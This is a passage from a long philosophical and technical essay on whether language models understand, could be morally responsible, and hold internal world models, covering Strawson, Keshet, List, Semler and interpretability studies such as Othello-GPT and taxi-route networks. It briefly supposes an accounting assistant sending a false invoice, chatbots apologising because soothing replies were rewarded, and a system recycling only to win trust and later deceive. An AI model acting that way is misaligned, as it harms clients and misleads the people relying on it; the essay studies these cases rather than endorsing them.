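Critics of the comparison between brains and language models point to several differences, including the ability to act. On Friston's version of the theory, a person can reduce a prediction error by changing her mind or by changing the world. For example, she expects a cup to be in her hand, so she reaches for it. During pretraining, a network can't change the text it is predicting. In 2024 Giovanni Pezzulo, Clark, Friston and colleagues argued that animals constantly test their models of the world by intervening in it, and that genuine understanding depends on this. So some of the theory's own defenders reject the inference from brains to chatbots. An agent that runs programs and reads the results does intervene, but this doesn't usually change its weights.

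Another difference is that animals have bodily needs. Critics of predictive processing have long asked why people don't stay in a dark, silent room, where nothing surprising happens, if their brains try to reduce error. Its defenders answer that the brain also predicts the state of the body. It expects enough sugar in the blood, so hunger is itself an error, and it soon drives the person to leave the room and find food. A language model has nothing comparable to hunger and no stake in whether its predictions are right. An animal may die if it is wrong about where the water is, but when a model is wrong about the next word, its weights are only adjusted slightly.

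These differences don't all matter equally to understanding. A system without a body would plausibly miss something about thirst, but it is much less likely to miss something about prime numbers. Having a stake in something seems to matter even less, since an anatomist can understand a disease she will never catch. Action matters more, because intervening is the best way to find out what causes what. People who only watched a barometer would see it fall before every storm. If they pushed the needle up and the storm still came, they could learn that the barometer doesn't cause storms.

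### Predicting without knowing the cause

Probably the best objection to the view that prediction leads to understanding is one the barometer example suggests, that people often predict things accurately without knowing what causes them. Babylonian astronomers discovered that eclipses recur in a cycle of 223 lunar months, a little over 18 years. As far as historians can tell, they had no theory of how the Earth's shadow falls on the Moon. Their cycle is also a compact summary of centuries of observations, so the example counts against the compression account too.

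Knowing the cycle isn't enough to answer other questions. Chen and colleagues mention the philosopher James Woodward's view that grasping how things are connected means being able to answer "What if things had been different?" For example, if the Moon's orbit weren't tilted, there would be a lunar eclipse every month. Someone can figure this out from knowing how the orbits work, but not from knowing only the cycle.

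Sutskever's side can reply that the Babylonian astronomers were predicting only one kind of event. For a system that also had to predict the phases of the Moon, the tides and the paths of spacecraft, a theory of gravity would be much more efficient than a separate cycle for each. A language model has to predict text about all of these, including explanations, failed experiments and exam questions about what would happen if the orbit were different. But the addition example suggests that training may do little to favor the better theory. If cruder rules fail only on rare questions, the theory would barely improve the model's predictions.

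A model's understanding is then a matter of degree, and may vary from subject to subject. Wei describes a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round. This counts as understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun in a classroom but not in a university seminar, although the child knows the same amount in both. To place a model on such a scale, we would have to ask it about cases unlike any in its training text, such as eclipses on an invented planet with two moons, and find out whether its answers depend on some internal representation of the orbits. A model that answered well and relied on such a representation would understand eclipses better than the Babylonian astronomers did, in every sense that Wilkenfeld or Woodward would recognise.

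## Could a predictive system be morally responsible? The main views

A system could understand a subject, such as eclipses, and still not be to blame for its mistakes. Aristotle tied responsibility to voluntary action and choice. Since the 1960s, philosophers have also studied how people hold one another responsible in practice, and much of the argument about AI relies on their work.

### Resentment and control

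In the lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson observed that if a man steps on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Strawson used the term *reactive attitudes* for resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses to the good or ill will people show us. He thought that regarding someone as responsible means regarding them as a proper target of these attitudes.

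If we learn that the man slipped, we may drop our resentment, but we still expect him to watch where he puts his feet. With a small child, or someone suffering from a delusion, we stop expecting the usual regard and take what Strawson called the *objective attitude*. We try to manage, treat or train them rather than quarrel with them.

Engineers usually take the objective attitude towards a language model, retraining it when it gives dangerous advice. Users get angry with chatbots, but this is weak evidence that chatbots are responsible, since people also swear at printers. A chatbot's apology isn't much better evidence. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, makes a similar point about dogs. Studies have found that dogs also look guilty when they have done nothing wrong but expect a scolding, although owners often take the look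 as a sign that the dog knows it did wrong. A chatbot may likewise apologise because training rewarded replies that soothe annoyed users.

Strawson says less about what a person must be able to do for blame to be fair. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an act if it comes from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that responds to reasons and is their own.

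Suppose two people each steal a scarf. One would have left it on the shelf if she had seen a guard, while the other has a compulsion and would have taken it anyway. Only the first thief's mechanism responds to reasons. For moral responsibility, Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism that recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in an intelligible pattern. But it needs to act on a good reason to do otherwise in only one possible case, because they think a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any.

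That may be true of people, but it is a risky assumption about language models, because training can produce many mechanisms with little central control. A model might refuse to help with a fraud when the prompt mentions the police, but not when it mentions a pensioner who will lose her savings. So experimenters would have to test each kind of reason separately.

Fischer and Ravizza also require ownership, because a hypnotist could implant a mechanism that responded to reasons, and we would hesitate to blame the victim for what it led her to do. They think people make their mechanisms their own by taking responsibility for them, usually while growing up. A child learns that her actions have effects and comes to accept, on good evidence, that other people may fairly praise or blame her for what she does.

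### Commitment and original intentionality

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be responsible. He is writing about systems based on the transformer, the attention-based network design that most language models use. His argument runs:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Such an agent needs original intentionality and the capacity to treat its actions as its own.
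3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack both original intentionality and the capacity to treat their actions as their own.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first premise by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The deception expresses a commitment, however bad, whereas the seizure doesn't. This seems right about those two cases, but we also blame a doctor who forgets to ask about allergies, and forgetting doesn't obviously express a commitment. Keshet could reply that the doctor's forgetting shows how weak her commitment to her patients was.

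For the second premise, he uses the example of a promise. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what she has committed to and can later recognise that she failed. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Similarly, a system with only derived intentionality might behave as if it had made a promise, but there would be no point of view from which it had made one.

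With the third premise, Keshet avoids the old dispute about determinism. He thinks people act freely when they act for reasons and regard their actions as their own, whether or not anyone could have predicted them. Someone who believes that machines can be responsible could accept the first three premises, so the argument depends almost entirely on the fourth.

### Sampling and choice

Part of Keshet's case for the fourth premise is that a language model's output can vary from run to run although the model has not chosen between the alternatives. Suppose the accounting assistant has received the request for a false invoice, and its answer depends on a single token. The model gives refusing a probability of 0.7 and complying 0.3. The software then adjusts these probabilities according to the temperature *T*:

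$$p_T(\text{comply}) = \frac{0.3^{1/T}}{0.3^{1/T} + 0.7^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the assistant complies 30% of the time, and a random number determines whether a particular client gets a false invoice. At 0.5, the formula gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), so it complies about 15% of the time. As the temperature approaches 0, so does the chance of complying. Software set to 0 takes the more probable token, so the assistant always refuses. The request, the timesheets and the model's weights are the same in every case. Whoever sets the temperature changes how often the fraud happens without giving the assistant any new reason for or against it.

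Keshet is therefore right that sampling isn't choosing. But the example doesn't explain what produced the 0.7 probability of refusing. If the manager produced genuine timesheets and that probability fell to 0.02, the model's probabilities would be responding to a relevant fact. At a temperature of 0, the assistant would refuse the false invoice and send the honest one without any element of chance. If anything in the system resembles weighing reasons, it is the computation that produces the probabilities before any sampling.

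### What the architecture can establish

Keshet also argues from training that the objective captures regularities in language rather than truth, and that the model learns from real text rather than its own output. The first claim is true of pretraining, but inferring from it that the model doesn't grasp meaning repeats the redescription fallacy. The second claim is false of post-training.

Keshet leaves open what original intentionality consists of and allows that it may be physical. It is therefore difficult to rule out by examining a network's design, because nobody knows which physical organisation gives people's thoughts their meaning. Commitment wouldn't appear in a description of a brain's neurons either. When Keshet writes that a model's output comes from a computation that "does not involve self-reference or ownership", he asserts the fourth premise without deriving it from the architecture.

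Keshet has better evidence in models' behavior. In one conversation a model may generate a statement that people ought to keep their promises, and in another a justification for breaking them. He says that the model has no capacity to reconcile the two or to treat either as binding. People contradict themselves too, but when shown both statements, they usually withdraw one or explain the difference. Experimenters can put both statements in a single prompt, see whether the model does the same, and check whether its answer affects what it does next. But a failure would count only against the model tested, not against every transformer.

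*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) compares a language model to a recording of a witness in court. Both may produce exactly the same words, but only the witness is obliged to tell the truth. The comparison is loose, because a recording plays the same answers whatever the lawyer asks, while a model can answer a question nobody has asked before. The paper adds that models stop resembling agents in new situations, under adversarial pressure and when their objectives conflict. These are sensible conditions to test, but if failing there is evidence that a model isn't an agent, then a later model's success would be some evidence that it is, and the architecture alone would not settle the question.

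### Whether a moral agent must feel

The philosopher Carissa Véliz has a different reason for denying that machines can be moral agents. In a 2021 paper, she called algorithms "moral zombies" because they have no feelings. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, quotes her main reasons. When we think about doing something, we imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this moves us to act or refrain. A moral agent doesn't need to have suffered every kind of pain, but it needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are. A system that had never felt anything could calculate that an act would hurt someone, but it couldn't care.

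Semler replies by imagining that engineers can give a robot any capacity except consciousness. She argues that the robot could still have the four capacities that moral agency requires.

The robot could *act*, because beliefs and desires can guide behaviour without any feeling. For example, someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling anything in particular about it. The robot could also have *moral concepts*. It would not know first-hand how pain feels, but it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is bad. We use a similar third-person concept when we think about other people's pain.

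*Responding to moral reasons* means noticing the facts that matter, counting them for or against an act, and changing one's decision if those facts change. Semler's example is a man who can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer one that will hurt nobody. He has to notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against the short route, and be able to take the longer one. Finally, *moral understanding* includes being able to explain why something is wrong and apply that explanation to a similar case. Semler sees nothing in any of this that requires feeling.

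Semler also points out that people understand harms they have never experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and we can see why hurting an octopus is wrong even though we don't know what its pain is like. The weakness of these examples is that everyone in them has felt something. Semler admits this, but says her opponents still have to explain why a small amount of feeling would make so much difference.

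The answer may depend on the kind of wrong. A system that had never felt anything could plausibly understand nearly everything wrong with a false invoice, because the main problems are that the statement is untrue and the client pays money he doesn't owe. Such a system seems much more likely to miss the main thing wrong with torture.

Semler's argument also has less force for anyone who follows Strawson closely. If blame is partly an attempt to make a wrongdoer feel our resentment, it loses part of its point when directed at a system that feels nothing, however well the system can explain what it did wrong. Semler accepts that some kinds of praise would be out of place, such as praise meant to please, and that people who base responsibility on emotion will not be persuaded. She doesn't think today's simple chatbots are moral agents either, but she claims that a lack of consciousness is not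 by itself the reason.

### Values that someone else chose

Even if an assistant did weigh reasons, its developers decided which reasons it would care about. It may seem unfair to blame the assistant for acting on values they chose.

Philosophers have discussed the same worry about people. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) retells Alfred Mele's story about two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann loves hard work, while Beth enjoys a more varied life. Their dean brings in scientists who replace Beth's values with copies of Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and wholeheartedly approves of doing so. Many people think Ann is responsible for how she lives and Beth isn't, although their minds now work the same way. If they are right, responsibility depends partly on how a person came to have her values.

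However, the scientists overrode values that Beth already had, whereas a newly pretrained model probably has no settled values for post-training to override. Another of Mele's stories therefore fits a language model better. A powerful being, Diana, assembles a human zygote atom by atom. She knows that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later will deliberate carefully and then do exactly what she wanted. In a modified version, she plans everything he ever does. Mele thinks that Ernie is not responsible.

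Others reply that Ernie is as responsible as anyone else with the same abilities. Gudmunsen quotes the philosopher Gary Watson, who finds it hard to see why a designer's purposes would take away someone's freedom if natural causes that determined the same actions would not. On this view, if genes and upbringing can fix what a person values without excusing her, it shouldn't matter whether somebody arranged them. Developers also foresee far less than Diana does, and models often surprise them.

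Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) make a more specific version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because others imposed the systems' values and the systems cannot critically revise them. On this version, even a designed system would escape the objection if it could examine its values and change them for good reasons, like a person who reasons her way out of a bigoted upbringing. Gudmunsen similarly concludes that design usually prevents a system from being responsible, but that some kinds of design might not.

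Blaming the developers doesn't automatically clear the system either. Two people who plan a robbery together can both be fully to blame for it, so even if Diana is guilty, Ernie may be guilty too.

### Choice as the best explanation

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a machine as an agent that makes choices, rather than looking for original intentionality inside it. In his account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions. It must have *intentional agency*, which means acting towards goals based on beliefs and desires. It must have *alternative possibilities*, or different courses of action open to it. It must also have *causal control*, so that its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does.

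Suppose we explain the assistant's refusal by saying that it believed the hours were false and wanted to keep the accounts honest. The assistant had causal control only if it would have sent the invoice without that belief and goal, and would also have refused in similar circumstances with them. Researchers could test both conditions by changing the relevant internal states, if they could find them.

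The condition about alternatives looks harder to meet. At a temperature of 0, the same weights and the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, so it may seem that the assistant could not have done otherwise. List replies that what a system can do depends on the level at which we describe it. An exact description of every number in the computer leaves only one outcome. A description of the assistant as an agent covers only its beliefs and goals, so it fits many different exact states, and some of these may lead to a refusal and others to an invoice. List thinks free will requires alternatives at the level of the agent, and he says the same about people, even if the exact state of their neurons leaves only one outcome. Like Hume, he doesn't think free choices must be unpredictable.

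Openness of this kind is very common, however. The description "a coin is spinning in the air" is compatible with both heads and tails, even if the coin's exact motion has already settled the result, and nobody thinks the coin chooses. List's test therefore has to rely mostly on its condition about agency to exclude such cases, which raises the question of whether the test is too easy to pass.

List says we should attribute free will to something only when treating it as a choosing agent is *clearly* the better explanation. He thinks a thermostat fails this test because, although we could say it "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer, we can explain it just as well as a simple mechanism. He thinks a chess program fails too, because we can describe it as a rule that takes each board position to the next. He seems to dismiss the program too quickly, since the rule is to make whichever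 move scores best by the program's own objective. List concedes in a footnote that someone could say this brings choice back in. In practice, the best way to anticipate a strong chess program is to ask which move would help it win. It is hard to see how a language model could pass the test while a good chess program failed.

List also suggests that a system may qualify if it is so complex that other kinds of explanation are practically infeasible. But if engineers later learned to read a model's weights easily, the model would hardly lose its free will as a result. He can answer that an explanation is only evidence of a capacity, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. That is reasonable, but it means people could agree about which explanation works best and still disagree about whether the system is really an agent. This leaves room for Keshet's objection, much like one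 Searle would make, that a useful way of predicting a system doesn't give it beliefs of its own.

List's test is probably too permissive if passing it is supposed to make something blameworthy, but he explicitly denies that it does. He thinks moral responsibility requires both free will, which great apes plausibly have, and moral agency, which includes the capacity for moral thought. So even if a chess program chooses to sacrifice its queen, that doesn't make it morally responsible for the choice.

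### Commitment and accountability

Responsible people often break rules, and Fleig-Goldstein thinks they are accountable because they are committed to the norms they broke. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, he says that someone with a commitment is prepared to criticise herself, or accept criticism, when she fails to live up to it, and to try to do better. On this view, an AI system could be accountable if its commitments to the relevant norms were strong enough.

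Fleig-Goldstein proposes to measure commitment to a norm by making the norm harder to follow, because he thinks we can't reliably find beliefs inside a network. For example, three people may all have some commitment to veganism, though one will eat meat when a restaurant serves nothing else, another only when starving on a desert island, and the third not even then. He argues that a system has such a commitment if it keeps adjusting its methods as its own limitations change, a capacity he calls meta-reflection.

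Whether someone deserves blame depends on why she failed. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking her dangerously has an excuse. If she misses it because she is upset about work, she deserves a ticket. If she keeps driving drunk, she should lose her licence, because she is no longer competent to drive. AI systems fail for reasons that have no familiar human counterpart, so Fleig-Goldstein thinks people will have to decide afresh which of their failures to excuse.

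On this account, a toaster that fetched bread when it had none, and ordered more online when the bread box was empty, would be committed to toasting bread. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this, but he doesn't think such a weak commitment makes the toaster responsible. A more serious problem is that his test measures how firmly a system pursues an aim, not why. He says that a system that recycled only to win people's trust and deceive them later would still be committed to recycling. Even if so, we would not praise it as we would someone who recycled for the sake of the environment.

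Fleig-Goldstein also regards anyone who can't improve as incompetent rather than wicked. A swindler who knows exactly what he is doing and will never change would then not count as a responsible agent, though most people would blame him all the more. The account seems better suited to deciding whom to trust with a task than who deserves resentment.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had already separated these two decisions in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). As Formosa and colleagues explain, Floridi and Sanders count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, acts without constant outside direction and changes its behaviour through experience. They call it a moral agent if it can also cause moral good or harm, even if it has no mental states. They hold that such an agent can be *accountable* without being *responsible*. It is the source of the harm, so people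 may monitor, modify, disconnect or delete it, but they have no grounds to blame it.

In Strawson's terms, this means taking the objective attitude throughout, so it is fair to ask what the word "moral" adds. The category is still useful. When a false invoice goes out, investigators need to know whether the model's own behaviour, the manager's instructions or a bug in the billing software caused it, and they can find out without deciding whether the model deserves blame.

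*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) opposes calling any machine a moral agent. It argues that if the purpose of holding someone accountable is to maintain or improve society, only humans should count as moral agents, because blaming a machine can hide that no suitable person is answering for the harm. This is a good reason to be careful about whom we name in an inquiry. But it would apply equally to a machine that met every condition for blame, so it doesn't establish whether any machine does.

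### Which thing would be responsible

If the assistant sends the false invoice, anyone who wants to blame it has to say what "it" is. List says that free will belongs to the whole system and not to the computer that runs it, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain. This rules out the hardware, but "it" could still mean the model's weights, the particular run that sent the invoice or the character the model presents to users.

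The *weights* contain the lasting dispositions that Hume thought blame requires. But they are a file of numbers that does nothing until someone runs it, and the same file can produce a refusal to help with one fraud and, at the same time, assistance with another. Developers also retrain models, and it is unclear whether the new file is to blame for the old one's outputs.

A single *running instance*, such as one conversation, sent the invoice. But if the company gave the manager's request to 1,000 instances at a temperature of 1, then on the earlier figures about 300 would send it. It would be strange to blame those 300 and praise the other 700, because they differ only in the random numbers they received. We do sometimes let luck affect how we judge people, as when two drivers are equally careless and only one hits a child. But that driver has to live with what she did and can try to make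 amends, whereas the instance may end with the conversation.

The *character* is what the manager thinks he is talking to. It has a name and a manner, and it promises to keep honest accounts and apologises when it doesn't. But a new prompt can replace it with a different character, and developers can give the same name and manner to a model with other weights. An actor who plays a poisoner hasn't killed anyone, and after the performance we can talk to the actor, who has commitments of her own. It is unclear whether there is anything like the actor behind a model's characters. Unlike the poisoning on stage, though, the invoice and the client's loss are real.

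With a person, these questions usually have the same answer. The woman who sent the invoice has the dispositions that led her to send it, remembers sending it and can decide to behave differently. The closest AI equivalent is probably an agent that runs for months and keeps its own records. If it discovered the false invoice, it could find the entry in its files, acknowledge the act as its own, refund the client and adopt a rule for next month's billing. List compares AI systems to corporations, and a company can likewise remain bound by a contract after everyone who signed it has left, because its records and procedures preserve the commitment.

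However, the manager may be able to edit the agent's records overnight. He could delete a promise it had made or insert one it hadn't, and the agent would have no way to detect the change in the morning. If someone could do that to a person, we would be reluctant to hold her to any promise she remembered making.

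## Do trained predictors model what they predict?

To apply List's test of causal control, researchers would have to find the state in which an accounting assistant registers that the hours are false, and then change it. They have done something similar with networks trained on board games and taxi routes, where they know exactly what the network should track. These experiments are the best evidence on whether training to predict can produce a *world model*, an internal representation that preserves the structure of a domain and that the system uses to produce its output.

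### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to read a fact from a network's internal numbers. For example, to find out whether a language model registers that the subject of a sentence is plural, they could record the model's internal states on thousands of sentences, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe is accurate on the test sentences, the states contain that information.

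However, a network might not use the information a probe finds in it. A probe can also detect something that merely correlates with the fact it was meant to find. Millière and Buckner describe a study in which Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect from a language model's internal states whether a statement was true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements, perhaps because they had learned to detect simple positive sentences of the kind found on Wikipedia.

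A *causal intervention* changes an internal state to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. If researchers switch the state from "plural" to "singular", the model should write "is" where it would have written "are". The hypothesis about what the state encodes usually comes from a probe. Researchers need one because disrupting a state can change the output without showing what the state encodes.

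Even together, the two methods don't show that a state can be mistaken. Millière and Buckner give the example of a brain state in a frog that is usually triggered by flies but sometimes by bees. If the state stands for whatever triggers it, it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Its response to a bee is a mistake only if the state is supposed to track flies, perhaps because evolution preserved it for helping frogs catch them. Similarly, a network's state could be mistaken about a fact if training preserved the state because tracking that fact improved the network's output.

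With such a standard, errors become useful evidence. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether the probe reads "plural" and whether correcting only that internal state corrects the verb. If both are true, the model probably chose the wrong verb because it had misrepresented the subject.

### A network trained on Othello moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A person given only a list of earlier moves would normally have to reconstruct the board to work out which moves are legal next.

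Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The data did not indicate that the squares formed a grid or that there were discs of two colours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

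They then trained probes to read the state of each square. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. It was wrong at least 20% of the time, while a more flexible probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The flexible probe might have computed the board from traces of the moves, so they also tried it on a network with random weights, where it was wrong about 26% of the time. Most of what the probe read must therefore have come from training.

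Li and colleagues intervened by altering the internal state until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every legal move it missed and every illegal one it included. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The average also fell, from 2.59 to 0.06, on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, so memorised games can't explain that result.

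*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. They were trained to detect black and white, but the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was up to 99.6% accurate, while one for the two colours reached only about 75%. A probe may therefore fail simply because researchers trained it to detect the wrong feature.

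The result also extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

But according to Millière and Buckner, Othello-GPT seems to compute the board with a "bag of heuristics" rather than as a programmer would. These heuristics are a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. For example, one neuron implements the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule doesn't apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board. It also gives the wrong result when one of those discs belongs to the other player, and later layers have to correct it.

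Nanda and colleagues also found that late in a game the network often settles on the legal moves before it has finished computing the board. They suggest that it has a shortcut for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the network's internal representation of the board at that stage still changed its predictions correctly, so it was using both the shortcut and the board.

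Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that next-token prediction can produce only statistics about which tokens follow which. A sceptic can reply that the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas no text completely determines the state of the world it describes. This difference is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot models the economy or the human body as accurately as Othello-GPT models the board.

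### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network's legal moves can be weak evidence that it has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

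Vafa and colleagues trained networks on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route had a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost every time. The first also found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. A probe could usually read the current intersection from any of the three networks.

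The researchers then used a stricter test, based on the fact that if two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any directions that can follow one can also follow the other. The network trained on shortest routes passed only about 10% of the time, and the one trained on random walks about 50%.

They also drew the street map that the random-walk network's routes implied. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few random errors could account for this, the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

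To show why this might matter in practice, the researchers sometimes forced a detour by replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With no detours, 99% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were valid. This fell to 66% when they replaced one turn in a hundred, and to 6% when they replaced one in ten. A program with the correct map would have found another valid route every time. The random-walk network was much more robust, and 51% of its routes were still valid when they replaced three turns in four.

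### An accurate map, unreliably used

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were very far from recovering the true map. Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internal states of the random-walk network and found an accurate map of Manhattan (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026).

Researchers could read 99.6% of the intersections from the network's internal state with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, they changed its recorded position while a taxi was one move from its destination. The network then produced the turn that would have been right from the new position in 93% of the test scenes. It never produced that turn without the change, and did so only 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection. To test whether the network had also encoded the streets, they inserted an intersection and gave the network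 a direction. The state for the correct next intersection increased most in 76.6% of cases.

The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a "goal compass", a set of states that encodes the direction of the destination. When they fixed the compass to point north, the taxi headed north. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations, so following the streets and heading toward the destination are separate abilities in this network.

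The network made illegal turns because it sometimes lost track of where it was. It represents each intersection by a direction in the space of its internal numbers, and several thousand of these directions share a small part of that space. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48.1 degrees. Since

$$\cos 48.1^\circ \approx 0.67$$

a signal for one intersection also registers at about two thirds of its strength on a typical nearest neighbour. If the correct signal weakens and there is enough noise, the network may act as though the taxi were somewhere else. Often this does no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

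The correct signal was weakest at positions on long rides that were still far from the destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of data like the training set but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. The stricter test of matching routes had the same flaw. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes and found that the network had registered the correct shared intersection in all of them, including the 94 pairs that failed.

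The network also seems to have been mistaken about the taxi's position at times. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the state for a wrong intersection had become the most active, and the network favoured turns that were possible there but not at the taxi's actual position. Removing the wrong state cut the probability that the network gave to illegal moves by more than half. This is the kind of evidence Millière and Buckner ask for, provided we accept that training gave the state the function of tracking the taxi's position.

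The reanalysis shows that it is risky to infer what a network represents from its mistakes, but it doesn't vindicate all three networks. In the one trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of intersections with the same accuracy. Vafa's probe had done much better on average, but an average can hide poor results at rarely visited intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the position signal after every move, the random-walk network's success with forced detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%.

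The networks probably differ largely because of their training data. Random walks show what happens after a wrong turn, which taxi routes that always follow the shortest path never do. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on random games handled detours almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games contain less information about what happens after one.

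Human writing is like the championship games in that people usually write with a purpose. But it also includes accounts of mistakes that other people have corrected, such as bug reports and write-ups of failed experiments. So we should expect a language model to represent the world more accurately in areas where people have written about what goes wrong.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and three colleagues turned to planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network to predict orbits, which it did very accurately, and then tested whether it had learned the law that explains them. According to Newton, the gravitational force between two bodies is

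$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

The researchers briefly trained the network further to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They reasoned that a network whose predictions already depended on something like Newton's law should learn this quickly and extend it correctly. Instead, its answers fitted what the paper calls a "nonsensical force law". *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure occurred even with 20 billion tokens of training data and that the reason was still unclear.

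This is the clearest case so far of prediction without explanation. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler had worked out that planets move in ellipses and how their speed changes. That is enough to predict where Mars will be next month, but not what would happen to Mars if the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, which takes a law relating mass to motion. By Woodward's standard, the network understood orbits about as well as someone who knew only Kepler's laws.

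The taxi experiments suggest some caution, though, because the force law, like the strange street map, came from the network's outputs. Someone might still find an internal state that tracks the pull of the Sun and show that the predicted orbit depends on it. But there is less reason to assume such a state exists than in the taxi case, because a network can predict a repeating orbit without any information about force, while a taxi network can hardly choose legal turns all over Manhattan without some information about the streets.

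### Language models

Each of these networks was trained on one narrow domain. World models are much harder to find in systems trained on all kinds of text, because researchers don't know in advance what those world models should contain.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Anthropic tried to trace the steps inside one of its own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The researchers found internal activity representing Texas between the question and the answer, and when they replaced it with activity representing California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the fact that Dallas is in Texas, which appeared in neither the question nor the answer, rather than only associating Dallas with Austin.

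The study also examined how the model writes rhyming verse. *The Cathedral and the Stones*, an essay in an online newsletter, reports that the model had candidate rhymes active before it began a line and then wrote towards one of them. A pure word-by-word predictor might be expected to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. The essay adds that in 2026 Maar and colleagues found similar planning in models with as few as a billion weights. When they inserted a state for a particular rhyme at the end of one line, the words leading up to the rhyme in the next line changed as well.

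In the second study, Anthropic was investigating its own product, and one reader of the essay objects that the company has a financial interest in making its models look sophisticated. Millière and Buckner point out that many cognitive scientists have a stricter idea of a world model, which a system must be able to use to try out possibilities before acting, not only to guide its next move. There is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves in this way. Choosing a rhyme in advance is a modest step in that direction, but it is far from comparing the results of several plans.

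Other results show that this ability can be uneven. Vafa and colleagues gave several language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues specified the arrangement completely. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further statements were allowed, scoring 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. The models in that test are now old, and newer ones might do better.

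In 2025, Marina Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues named a related failure *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then apply them. The models usually defined the concepts correctly but often failed to apply them. In one example, a model correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

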